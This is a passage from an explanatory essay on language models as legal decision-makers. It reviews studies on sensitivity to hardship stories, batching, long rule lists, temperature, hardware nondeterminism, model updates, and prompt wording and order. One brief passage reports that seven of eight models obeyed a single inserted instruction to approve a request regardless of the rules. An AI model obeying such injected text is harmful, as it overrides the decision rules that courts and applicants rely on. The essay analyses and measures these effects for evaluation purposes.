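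### Hardship stories and fixed thresholds

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested emotional stories on a larger scale, although not in court cases. They wrote nine scenarios about grade appeals, loans and emergency care, each with a clear rule. In one, a homeowner's credit score is 672 and the lender requires 680. Some prompts added a vivid account of the homeowner's hardship, and others added an equally long passage about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden. Eight models answered each version 20 times.

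The hardship stories lowered the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 higher. Chun and Elkins express this as Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The formula gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 40% to 50% gives an *h* of 0.20, while a rise from 0% to 10% gives 0.64. Chun and Elkins found an *h* of 0.003, equivalent to a change from 50% to 50.15%. They put the usual effect on people at 0.3 to 0.8, equivalent to a change from 50% to between 65% and 86%.

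The human figures come from other studies, such as a review of research on jurors who heard evidence and then had to disregard it. Nobody gave the nine scenarios to people. A loan officer who sees a score of 672 and a minimum of 680 might also refuse the loan, however sad the story, so the claim that models are a hundred times steadier than people rests on comparing models on an easy task with people on harder ones.

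Even without an instruction to ignore the story, the shift was 1 point, which was indistinguishable from zero. But when Chun and Elkins altered a decisive fact, such as the credit score, the decision changed correctly 82% of the time.

Unclear cases are a better test of whether emotion matters, but there is less evidence on them. In three scenarios without a definite answer, the stories raised approvals by an average of 2.3 points. In one of these, which asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", approvals rose by 8.2 points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 17.9. That range is too wide to establish an effect, but it doesn't rule out a large one.

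Chun and Elkins also tested models on five immigration scenarios. Emotional stories raised approvals by a small but statistically detectable 0.8 points. Llama-3-8B had the largest rise, at 6.1 points. Accounts of torture had no effect on whether models accepted a late asylum claim, perhaps because applying a deadline requires no judgment.

An average shift near zero can also occur when many decisions change in opposite directions. In the main experiment, only 2.9% of decisions differed between the emotional and neutral versions. But in a small trial with more manipulative stories, 43% of the paired decisions differed, even though the average shift was only 0.6 points.

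Other kinds of text do influence models. Seven of the eight models followed a single added instruction to approve the request regardless. Tone can also influence a model, at least when it compares two answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that a cue labelled "sentiment" biased all eight of the decision models tested as judges.

### Whether ignoring sympathy is a merit

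If two officers have the same legal case, one should not stay in prison because he is less likeable. A model that ignores likeability treats them equally. It also avoids an influence that is hard for a defendant to challenge on appeal, since none of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

Posner and Saran lean towards the opposite view. Their work is part of a debate between formalists, who want judges to apply the law whatever the result, and legal realists, who observe that judges also consider justice and policy. A realist may welcome judges doing so, because no legislature foresees every case and a rigid rule sometimes produces an absurd or cruel result. Judges who avoided the Kansas limit may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. On this view, a model that never departs from the rule lacks something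 a good judge has.

Posner and Saran's main evidence is that GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as the law students did. Few people think students make better judges than professionals, so they conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals. This doesn't follow, because students could be better at putting irrelevant details aside and worse at nearly everything else a judge does. Experience may teach judges when to show mercy, but it may also teach them to trust their first impression of a defendant.

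Whether remorse is relevant also depends on the decision. An officer's later regrets are little evidence of whether he committed a crime, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as a sign that the officer never intended to help the criminals. A parole board has better reason to consider remorse, because it may indicate whether the prisoner will offend again. A model that ignored remorse in parole decisions could miss relevant evidence.

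A court could try to solve this by telling the model when sympathy should count, which would at least make the policy public. This did not work when Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. The model mentioned one officer's work for reconciliation but dismissed it, and treated the two officers the same. As a side effect of the instruction, the earlier decision no longer influenced the result. Newer models may follow such an instruction better, but a court would have to test this before relying on it.

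### Many cases in one prompt

A judge who hears 23 cases in a day may treat the last one differently because of those before it. Models can have a similar problem when a user puts many cases into one prompt, which saves money because the model reads the instructions only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested five small open models, which checked 2,000 online comments for harm and marked 2,000 school answers. The models judged each item alone and in random groups of 25.

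Putting the same items into different random groups changed 11% to 22% of the small models' decisions and 6% to 15% of the larger models' decisions. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed 4% to 8% of the small models' decisions. One model marked a pupil's correct answer as correct when it saw the answer alone, as partly correct in two groups, and as correct in a third.

This closely resembles occasion noise, because only the item's surroundings changed. An ordinary accuracy check would barely detect the effect, because the models' agreement with human labels stayed about the same as some decisions improved and others got worse.

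Position in the queue also mattered. When Xie and Alanwar kept an item in its place and reordered most of the others, 4% of decisions changed for items in first place, compared with about 10% to 12% for those further down. The first item is the only one the model judges before writing any other verdict. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another group changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9% to 26%.

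Judging in groups also added bias. Gemma-4 classed 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time, but 31% when it judged them in groups. Three of the four larger models also became more lenient in groups, by 9 to 17 points. A majority vote over fifteen random groups should cancel out most of the noise, but it still differed from the verdict on the item judged alone in 8% to 18% of cases.

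The effect depended heavily on how clear the cases were. When the models judged whether customer reviews were positive, an easy task, a new grouping changed only 3% to 4% of the decisions.

### Earlier verdicts in a conversation

A user can also give a model one case after another in the same conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no judgments on computer code, online comments and meals. Each item came either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, which were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly mixed.

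The earlier judgments reversed the model's usual verdict in 15.3% of the comparisons. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance is unlikely to explain most of these reversals, because the models' answers to the same item in a fresh conversation agreed about 97% of the time. The effect was roughly twice as large on items the model was already uncertain about.

Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty, although a follow-up test found some further change in one small model. This doesn't resemble fatigue, which should grow with the amount of work. The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. Temkit concludes that models follow the run of earlier answers, but his scores, as he defines them, mean that the verdicts moved away from it. Human judges also differ in whether they tend to repeat or reverse their last decision.

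Earlier cases can also be useful. Courts are supposed to follow precedent, and a model can learn from past decisions too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao et al., 2026) cites work by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions guided models to the right result better than general rules did in most of the communities studied. Unlike a precedent, which a court chooses for its relevance, the previous case in a queue is there by chance.

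A court can remove the accidental influence of earlier cases by starting a new conversation for each case, as Temkit recommends. Xie and Alanwar give similar advice for ambiguous items, and say that storing the shared instructions for reuse avoids most of the extra cost. Judges have no such remedy because they cannot forget earlier hearings.

### Many rules at once

Starting a fresh conversation does not help if the list of rules is itself long. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to decide whether an AI system's replies broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its own models. The models checked 500 conversations against each rule separately and against the whole list at once.

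In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the system suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that the reply broke that rule, but it found no violation when it saw all 57 rules. Seeing all the rules together significantly changed the six models' judgments on 65% to 79% of them, almost always making the judgments more lenient.

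More leniency may be justified, because one rule can limit another, which is why lawyers read a statute as a whole. In another example from Liao and colleagues, a slightly drunk passenger asked whether to take over from a much drunker driver, and the system replied yes. GPT-OSS-120B classed this reply as encouraging illegal behaviour when it was given only the rule against that, but as safe advice when it was given the full list. A human judge might also find this case difficult. The model's leniency in the melatonin case is harder to defend, because it cited no other rule that excused the advice.

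The models also became less consistent as the list grew. With two rules, the verdict on the list conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 it did so in 40% to 80%. Part of this increase may occur because more separate checks give a model more chances to make an error. For example, a model might raise a false alarm in 2% of separate checks and never when it sees the whole list. Two separate checks would then produce at least one false alarm in 4% of conversations, and 57 would do so in 68%, without any change in how the model treats each rule. The increase therefore does not prove that a model becomes steadily more lenient as the list gets longer.

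Telling the models to judge every rule before giving a final verdict made three of them more consistent and two, including Claude Haiku 5.5, less consistent. Retraining a model or rewriting the rules helped more. If a court used a model to check a defendant's conduct against a long statute, asking about the offences together rather than separately could by itself change how many violations the model found.

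## Why the same prompt can get different answers

A model can give different verdicts on the same case even when it gets the same prompt in a fresh conversation each time. These differences are its sampling variance. They arise partly by design, because the program uses chance to pick its words, and partly from how computers round numbers.

### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every token it knows a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to them:

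*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, *pᵢ* is its probability, and the sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the temperature. A low temperature increases the differences between scores, and a high one reduces them.

Suppose a model can answer only "grant", with a score of 2, or "deny", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the probability of "grant" is e²/(e² + e), or 73%. At temperature 0.5, the formula doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probability rises to 88%. Two independent runs disagree if the first grants and the second denies or the other way round, so the chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*):

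| Temperature | Probability of "grant" | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The formula cannot divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the program simply takes the token with the highest score.

Changing the temperature doesn't affect which token has the higher score. If the right decision here is "deny", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the model more consistent but raises its share of wrong answers from 73% to 88%. At temperature 0, every run would give the same wrong answer.

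Temperature also makes little difference when one score is far ahead. With scores of 8 and 1, "grant" still has a probability of 97% at temperature 2. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how people and a model interpret sentences, for example, the model's answers stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2.

The choice of temperature is somewhat arbitrary. For the war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran set GPT-4o to 0.7 to reflect "the natural variability in judicial decision-making". They found no significant differences at 0.3 or 1, but they took 0.7 from common practice in AI research, not from any measurement of judges.

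### Reasoning adds more branches

Models often write out an analysis before they give a verdict. Each token becomes part of the text they use to predict the next one, so a random choice early in the analysis can affect everything after it.

Suppose a model's analysis of a parole case starts with the prisoner's criminal record in 60% of runs and with his progress in prison in the other 40%. The model grants parole in 10% of the runs that start with his record and 90% of those that start with his progress. Overall, it grants parole in 42% of runs, and two runs disagree 49% of the time. But in every run, by the time the model reaches its verdict, it gives a probability of 90% to either granting or denying parole. Anyone who looked only at that probability would greatly overestimate how consistent the model's verdicts are across runs.

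Something similar seems to happen with real legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked a legal expert to review pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite sides. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. For example, the models concluded in some runs that a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and in others that it didn't.

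### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the text may then differ.

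*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that the order of the additions changes mainly for some reason other than processor timing. The usual explanation is that the many processors in a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the company's researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was exactly the same every time.

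They traced the problem to how servers group requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up the calculations differently depending on the size of the group. Group size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The answer about a prisoner could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, which is as irrelevant to the case as when the judge last ate.

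To measure the effect, the researchers asked the open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the group. All 1,000 texts came out identical, but the system ran slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to software that nobody has yet optimised.

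The same prompt can still get different answers on different hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models without random draws on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of prompts processed together. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. The variation almost disappeared when the computer stored numbers with more digits. Reasoning models were especially sensitive because their two most likely next tokens often had nearly equal probabilities.

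Even on the same chip, the format a computer uses to store numbers can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched six fairly small models between two common number formats, and 49% to 100% of the prompts produced a different text. A different text can still give the same verdict, so these figures overstate how often a court's decision would change.

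### Updates to the model

A provider can also replace the model. Users often request a model by a general name, such as one ending in "latest", and the provider can switch that name to a newer version without telling them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name for Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers, and did not record which version answered in its main runs. In a separate check on the same day, one version answered all 2,250 requests, but a court that did not record the version could not tell whether the same one had assessed two prisoners.

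Asking for a specific version helps only while that version remains available. Ayyagari (2026) had to drop a planned comparison in *Pinned and Still Unstable* because an older version of Google's Gemini disappeared from the company's cloud platform during the study. An appeal court could face the same problem if it tried to repeat a lower court's query. A replacement model may give a different answer, as Grimmelmann and colleagues found when the successor to davinci-003 favored the other filing date in the prenuptial case.

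A model update is hard to recognise from changed answers alone. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) put 224 medical questions to GPT-4o-mini in January and again in July, and 96.0% of its first answers matched. The other 4% might reflect a change in the model, but sampling variance could easily produce as many differences. To distinguish these causes, a court could run a fixed set of test cases twice on one day and again some months later. An update is likely if the answers differ more between the two dates than between the two runs on the same day.

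Repeating the prompt does not remove the effect of a model update, because every later run uses the new model. If the new model is stricter, it will be stricter with everyone assessed after the update, much as Virginia's 2004 change to its cutoff affected every later offender near the cutoff.

### How often legal answers change

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 American federal appeals in which one of the three judges dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side, and change the names so that the models being tested would not recognise the case. They then asked three other models which side should win, putting each case to each model 20 times at temperature 0.

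*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an easier legal task. The models had to classify a statement as following from a contract, contradicting it or not being mentioned in it. The researchers sent the same request 12 times for each of 30 contracts.

| Study | Model | Questions on which any answer differed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
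| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 83.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 82.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jev | 3.3% | 80.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | 81.7% |

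The third column counts a question even if only one answer differed from the rest. If 19 out of 20 answers agree, two randomly chosen runs will disagree 10% of the time, while an even split makes them disagree 53% of the time. GPT-4o would therefore have given a different answer on a second run in 4% to 23% of the appeals. The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range, because on many of the unstable questions nearly all the answers agreed.

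These results do not prove that newer models are steadier. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose cases that had divided judges and told o1 to make both sides' arguments equally strong, while a contract usually gives a clearer answer. Thirty contracts are also a small sample, so a model that never varied on them could still vary on up to about 10% of such questions.

Language models can be as inconsistent when summarising law as when deciding cases. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in a set of court judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with settings meant to make the runs identical. One run found 78 issues and the other 83, but only 63 appeared in both lists. Agreement between the two runs was about as high as agreement between the model and human experts.

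### A model that barely varied

A small legal noise audit found almost no sampling variance. In *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, Ng, Reese and Zeneli (2025) gave two models the facts of 40 US Supreme Court cases and asked 20 times per case whether the first-named party should win. Llama 3.3 gave the same verdict on a case every time. DeepSeek gave its usual verdict for the case in 98.5% of runs.

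The models' answers had very little noise, but Llama agreed with the Supreme Court in only 47.5% of the cases, and DeepSeek in 45%. Always favouring the first party would have been right 70% of the time, because that party had won 28 of the 40 cases.

The models' consistency in the noise audit may come partly from the prompt. Ng and colleagues told the models to write the verdict before the reasons, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told theirs to think step by step before answering. The reasons in the noise audit varied from run to run, but they came too late to affect the verdict. The two studies also used different models and cases, so the order may not fully explain the difference in consistency.

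### Repeated runs in other fields

Larger experiments outside law show that some models are much more consistent than others. Ayyagari had four models choose the better of two answers to thousands of questions, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with each model's version fixed. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts on the same set. Nearly all of these changes came from a minority of close comparisons, where about 40% of the verdicts changed. The changes mostly cancelled out when Ayyagari used the verdicts to rank the models that had written the answers, and the top of Gemini's ranking stayed the same in all ten runs. This cancelling out wouldn't help a defendant, who gets a single verdict.

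*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models on uncertain cases, such as whether a message was toxic. The models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts under three trivial tests. Only one test repeated the prompt exactly, and another swapped the order of two arguments, so exact repetition alone may change fewer verdicts. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model judging medical images gave different verdicts on 3 of 60 images (5%) across two identical runs.

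Lowering the temperature reduces these changes more in some models than in others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly compare pairs of closely matched answers. GPT-4o-mini departed from its majority verdict 13.3% of the time at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 13.9% and 7.9%. Yagubyan randomised which answer came first, so some of the variation at temperature 1 reflects answer order rather than chance.

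### What averaging can fix

A court could run a model several times and follow the majority. In the parole example at temperature 1, each run has a 73% chance of granting parole, and a majority of five runs would grant it 87.6% of the time. Two courts that each used five runs would still disagree in about 22% of such cases (2 × 0.876 × 0.124). With eleven runs each, they would disagree in about 9%.

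Taking the majority of several runs helps much less in the closest cases. If the scores are 1.1 and 1, the probability of "grant" is 52%, and the majorities from two sets of eleven runs disagree 49% of the time, almost as often as two single runs. Yagubyan found that, on average, eleven runs were enough to match the majority of fifty runs with 95% probability, but the least stable questions needed fifteen.

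For numerical answers, such as the length of a sentence, averaging *n* independent runs changes the error equation to:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/*n*

If a model's bias and noise are both one year, a single run has a mean squared error of 2. Averaging 25 runs lowers it to 1.04, and more runs can't bring it below 1.

The contract experiment shows the same limit. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the wrong answer on 5 of the 30 contracts in all twelve runs, so no vote among those runs could correct those errors. For the four models, taking a majority of three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points and tripled the cost. Coding tests also have little variation to average out. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that, on about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five.

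### Sampling variance and a judge's off days

Repeated runs of one model are like repeated answers from one person, so sampling variance resembles occasion noise. In a set of psychological tests, *CogGym* (2026) found that a model's repeated answers at temperature 1 varied less than answers from different people, with variability ranging from 10% of that across people for Claude Opus to 72% for GPT-5.2.

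If judges do become harsher before lunch, people whose cases come late in the queue are worse off, whereas a random draw disadvantages no group. Courts still do not accept chance as a way to decide cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give the example of James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's Supreme Court removed from office after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin.

Sampling variance is much easier to deal with than a judge's moods. A court can measure it by running the prompt a hundred times and reduce it by averaging the results. It can also remove nearly all the variation by running a fixed version of an open model at temperature 0 on its own computers, with software like that of Thinking Machines. A court that uses a commercial service has less control.

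Another way to get repeatable answers is to fix the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random draws. This is not fully reliable on commercial services, where 24 of Posner and Saran's 100 decisions changed despite fixed seeds. Even when it works, it doesn't show how close the case is. In the parole example, about 27% of seeds would produce "deny" at temperature 1. If the court chose one of them, the prisoner would be refused every time, and nobody would see that most other seeds would have led to his release. Temperature 0 has the same problem, since it gives the same answer whether the leading token has a probability of 51% or 99%.

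*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) objects to deterministic models because a single repeatable answer hides the range of answers the model could have given. That range is useful. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated Jev's marking of chemistry answers five times, every verdict that changed had an average probability within 10 points of 50%. A court could send such cases to a human judge, but it would usually have to find them by repeating the prompt, since many providers no longer reveal the probabilities.

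A model may give unstable answers on a case that is not legally close. Only 24 of the 500 appeals were unstable for all three of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Consistent answers can also be wrong. On a further 93 contracts, Zhang and colleagues asked each question twelve times in four different layouts, and answers that never changed were still wrong 8% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Repeating a prompt also does not measure the effect of wording, which *JudgeSense* (2026) found to be larger than the effect of repetition.

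Because repeating a prompt is easy, people can also abuse it by rerunning the prompt until they get the answer they want. In the parole example, a lawyer who wants the answer "deny" has a 27% chance of getting it from one run but a 79% chance of getting it at least once in five runs. If each side in a contract case submits a model's answer as evidence, as Arbel and Hoffman propose, it should have to disclose every run it made.

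## How wording, format and choice of model change the verdict

Prompt variance is the difference between a model's answers to prompts that mean the same but are worded or laid out differently. Running one prompt a hundred times measures only sampling variance, so the court still wouldn't know whether different wording would have changed the answer.

Suppose a court could put a parole case to a model in three equivalent wordings. If a clerk picks one at random, the model grants parole half the time. Counting a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance of the answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which splits into two parts:

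| Wording | Chance of a grant, *p* | Variance between runs, *p*(1 − *p*) | Squared distance of *p* from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

Repeating one wording reduces only the variance within wordings, 0.143. If the clerk picks one wording at random and runs it nine times, the share of grants has a variance of 0.107 + 0.143/9, or 0.123. Running each of the three wordings three times also takes nine runs, but the variance is only 0.143/9, or 0.016. A clerk who ran wording A a hundred times would see about 90 grants and might think the case was easy.

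### Measuring the effect of wording

Measuring prompt variance by comparing the share of grants under each wording overstates the effect when each wording is run only a few times. Suppose all three wordings had a 50% chance of a grant and each was run twice. One wording could easily produce two grants and another none. On average, the shares would have a variance of 0.083, although the wording made no difference.

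Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, worked out the size of this error. They had models choose the better of two answers, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. With *K* wordings and *R* runs of each wording in each order, the usual estimate is too high by:

(*K* − 1) × *U* / (2*KR*)

Here *U* is the chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree. The error shrinks with more runs and is largest for models that vary a lot from run to run. For yes-or-no decisions, Feng and colleagues' measure is twice the variance in the table above.

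Feng and colleagues base their correction on how often separate runs agree. The usual method in effect also compares each run with itself, and because a run always agrees with itself, runs of the same wording look more alike than they are. The correction leaves out these self-comparisons. In the parole example, two separate runs agree 71.3% of the time with the same wording and 39.3% of the time with different wordings. These figures would be equal if wording had no effect. With three wordings, dividing the difference of 0.32 by three gives the variance between wordings, 0.107. This estimate is correct on average even with only two runs of each wording.

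To check the correction, the researchers gave a model identical prompts but analysed them as if they were worded differently, so the true value was zero. With two runs of each, the usual estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005.

The correction also reversed a comparison between two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 3. By the usual estimate, Qwen was more sensitive to wording (0.025 against Gemma's 0.019). After the correction, Gemma was more sensitive (0.018 against Qwen's 0.005), because most of Qwen's apparent sensitivity was run-to-run variation. The reversal is well supported for the 50 items tested but less certain for others.

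Lowering the temperature can make the effect of wording larger. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model grants parole 60% of the time with one wording and 40% with another. At temperature 0, it always grants parole with the first wording and always refuses with the second. The total variance is still 0.25, but the part due to wording has risen from 0.01 to 0.25.

Qwen3.6 showed a similar pattern when Feng and colleagues lowered its temperature from 1 to 0. The chance that two runs of the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while the corrected measure of wording dependence rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The usual estimate was 0.055 at both temperatures, so it did not show this increase. The model still became more consistent overall, since agreement between runs with different prompts rose from 57% to 71%. But a court that tested it at temperature 0 only by repeating one prompt would have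 found almost perfect consistency.

### The order of the options

At temperature 0, the order of the two answers affected Qwen more than the wording did (0.178 against 0.054). Asking the question in both orders cancels out a preference for one position, but often produces a tie. Feng and colleagues combined four votes on each item, one for each combination of two wordings and two orders. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised the share of two-two ties from 19% to 39%. Across several sets of runs at temperature 0, Qwen produced 929 such ties. In 905 of them, every vote went to whichever answer came first, a preference that a court asking in only one order would have mistaken for a verdict.

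Changing the format can also reduce one kind of sensitivity while increasing another. In an exploratory test, prompts with worked examples made Qwen almost insensitive to wording, but its dependence on answer order rose from 0.098 to 0.167.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

A model's answer to a legal question can depend heavily on the wording. Jonathan Choi's rewordings of five disputes, which Arbel and Hoffman reanalysed, changed both the facts and the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) kept the facts fixed and changed only the question. It used 138 short insurance cases, including one about whether a policy that covers car "accessories" pays for a damaged navigation device. Nine versions of the question asked the model whether the person was covered, whether the person was not covered, whether it agreed or disagreed with either statement,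 or which of two options was right. The study also reversed the order of "yes or no" and of the two options.

They tested 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4, for a total of 2,070 combinations of a case and a model. In 2,061 of them, at least one version of the question produced a different verdict from the others. For two versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), asking whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered, instead of covered, changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 and 46 percentage points.

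Requiring the same verdict on all nine questions is a strict test, and some of the questions are hard for people too, such as whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine questions in 125 of the 138 cases. Still, about 18% of its answers differed from its majority verdict on the case, which is a lot for a change in wording that should not matter.

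The smallest models may not have been interpreting the policies. The answers from one version of Llama with a billion parameters split five to four in 129 cases. A model that answered "yes" or "A" to everything would produce that split, because "yes" means "covered" in some questions and "not covered" in others.

The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 Americans who had judged the same cases. When they asked the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. The better 70-billion-parameter Llama accounted for 52%, and no other model exceeded 27% with any wording. With the most favourable cutoff, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people in 83% of cases, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

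GPT-4 got one insurance case badly wrong. A sculptor's cracked bathtub leaked paint through the floor, and the policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did. Such errors matter because American judges who look for a text's "ordinary meaning" want to know how ordinary people would understand it.

All of these models are old by late 2026. GPT-2, the oldest, dates from 2019, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the initial training on text because Judge Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about landscaping, had argued that this initial training teaches a model how people use words. Their results are good evidence against his argument but weak evidence about current models. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5, tested in a follow-up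 by Petersen and two colleagues, was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not match people's well.

### Typing errors and informal spelling

The trend towards robustness is clearer for spelling. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, gave four models 3,822 short texts about two people, for example two employees on a double shift. The models had to decide which person, if either, the text singled out as fitting a description such as lacking stamina. The researchers then added typing errors, informal spellings or missing punctuation without changing the content. The flip rate is the share of texts on which the model's decision changed:

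| Model | Released | Missing punctuation | Typing errors | Informal spelling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 4.3% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | June 2026 | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

These figures are for moderate noise, with typing errors in about a quarter of the words. The two newest models changed far fewer decisions than the older ones. Four models are too few to separate the effects of age, size and training, but size alone does not explain the difference, because Gemma, a fairly small model, was the most robust. Some of GPT-5.4's changed decisions may be ordinary run-to-run variation, since the rate of change hardly depended on the kind of error.

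In the weaker models, most flips went in one direction. Typing errors led Llama to single out a person in 240 texts that it had previously judged neutral, and had the opposite effect in only 2. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 30 and 24. The errors therefore biased Llama's decisions but added only a little noise to GPT-5.4's.

None of these texts was a court document, so courts would have to test the effect on their own files. If a model consistently favored or penalized spelling errors, it would treat prisoners who write their own applications differently from those whose lawyers write for them.

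### Severe and lenient models

Choosing a model is like drawing a judge, because some models are more severe than others. In the insurance experiment, the plain yes-or-no question produced these totals:

| Who decided | "Covered" verdicts in 138 cases |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained to follow instructions | 0 |
| Llama 70B | 28 |
| Llama 70B, trained to follow instructions | 59 |
| GPT-4 | 77 |
| Majority of people | 84 |
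| Gemma 7B, trained to follow instructions | 131 |
| Llama 1B | 138 |

The extreme totals come from small models that gave the same answer in nearly every case. The two models that best matched people's answers, GPT-4 and the instruction-trained Llama 70B, found for the policyholder in 56% and 43% of cases. That 13-percentage-point gap is close to the difference of about 11 points that typically separates two randomly chosen judges in the American bail court Shroff and Vamvourellis studied. Extra training more than doubled the 70-billion-parameter Llama's total, so two versions of one model can differ as much as a severe judge and a lenient one.

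Many courts assign judges at random, which stops either side from picking a favourable one. A court that uses a model has to choose which one, and may do so based on price or on which company already supplies its software. If the model happens to produce severe verdicts, everyone who comes before that court is judged more severely, even though nobody decided that the court should be stricter.

### Who chooses the wording

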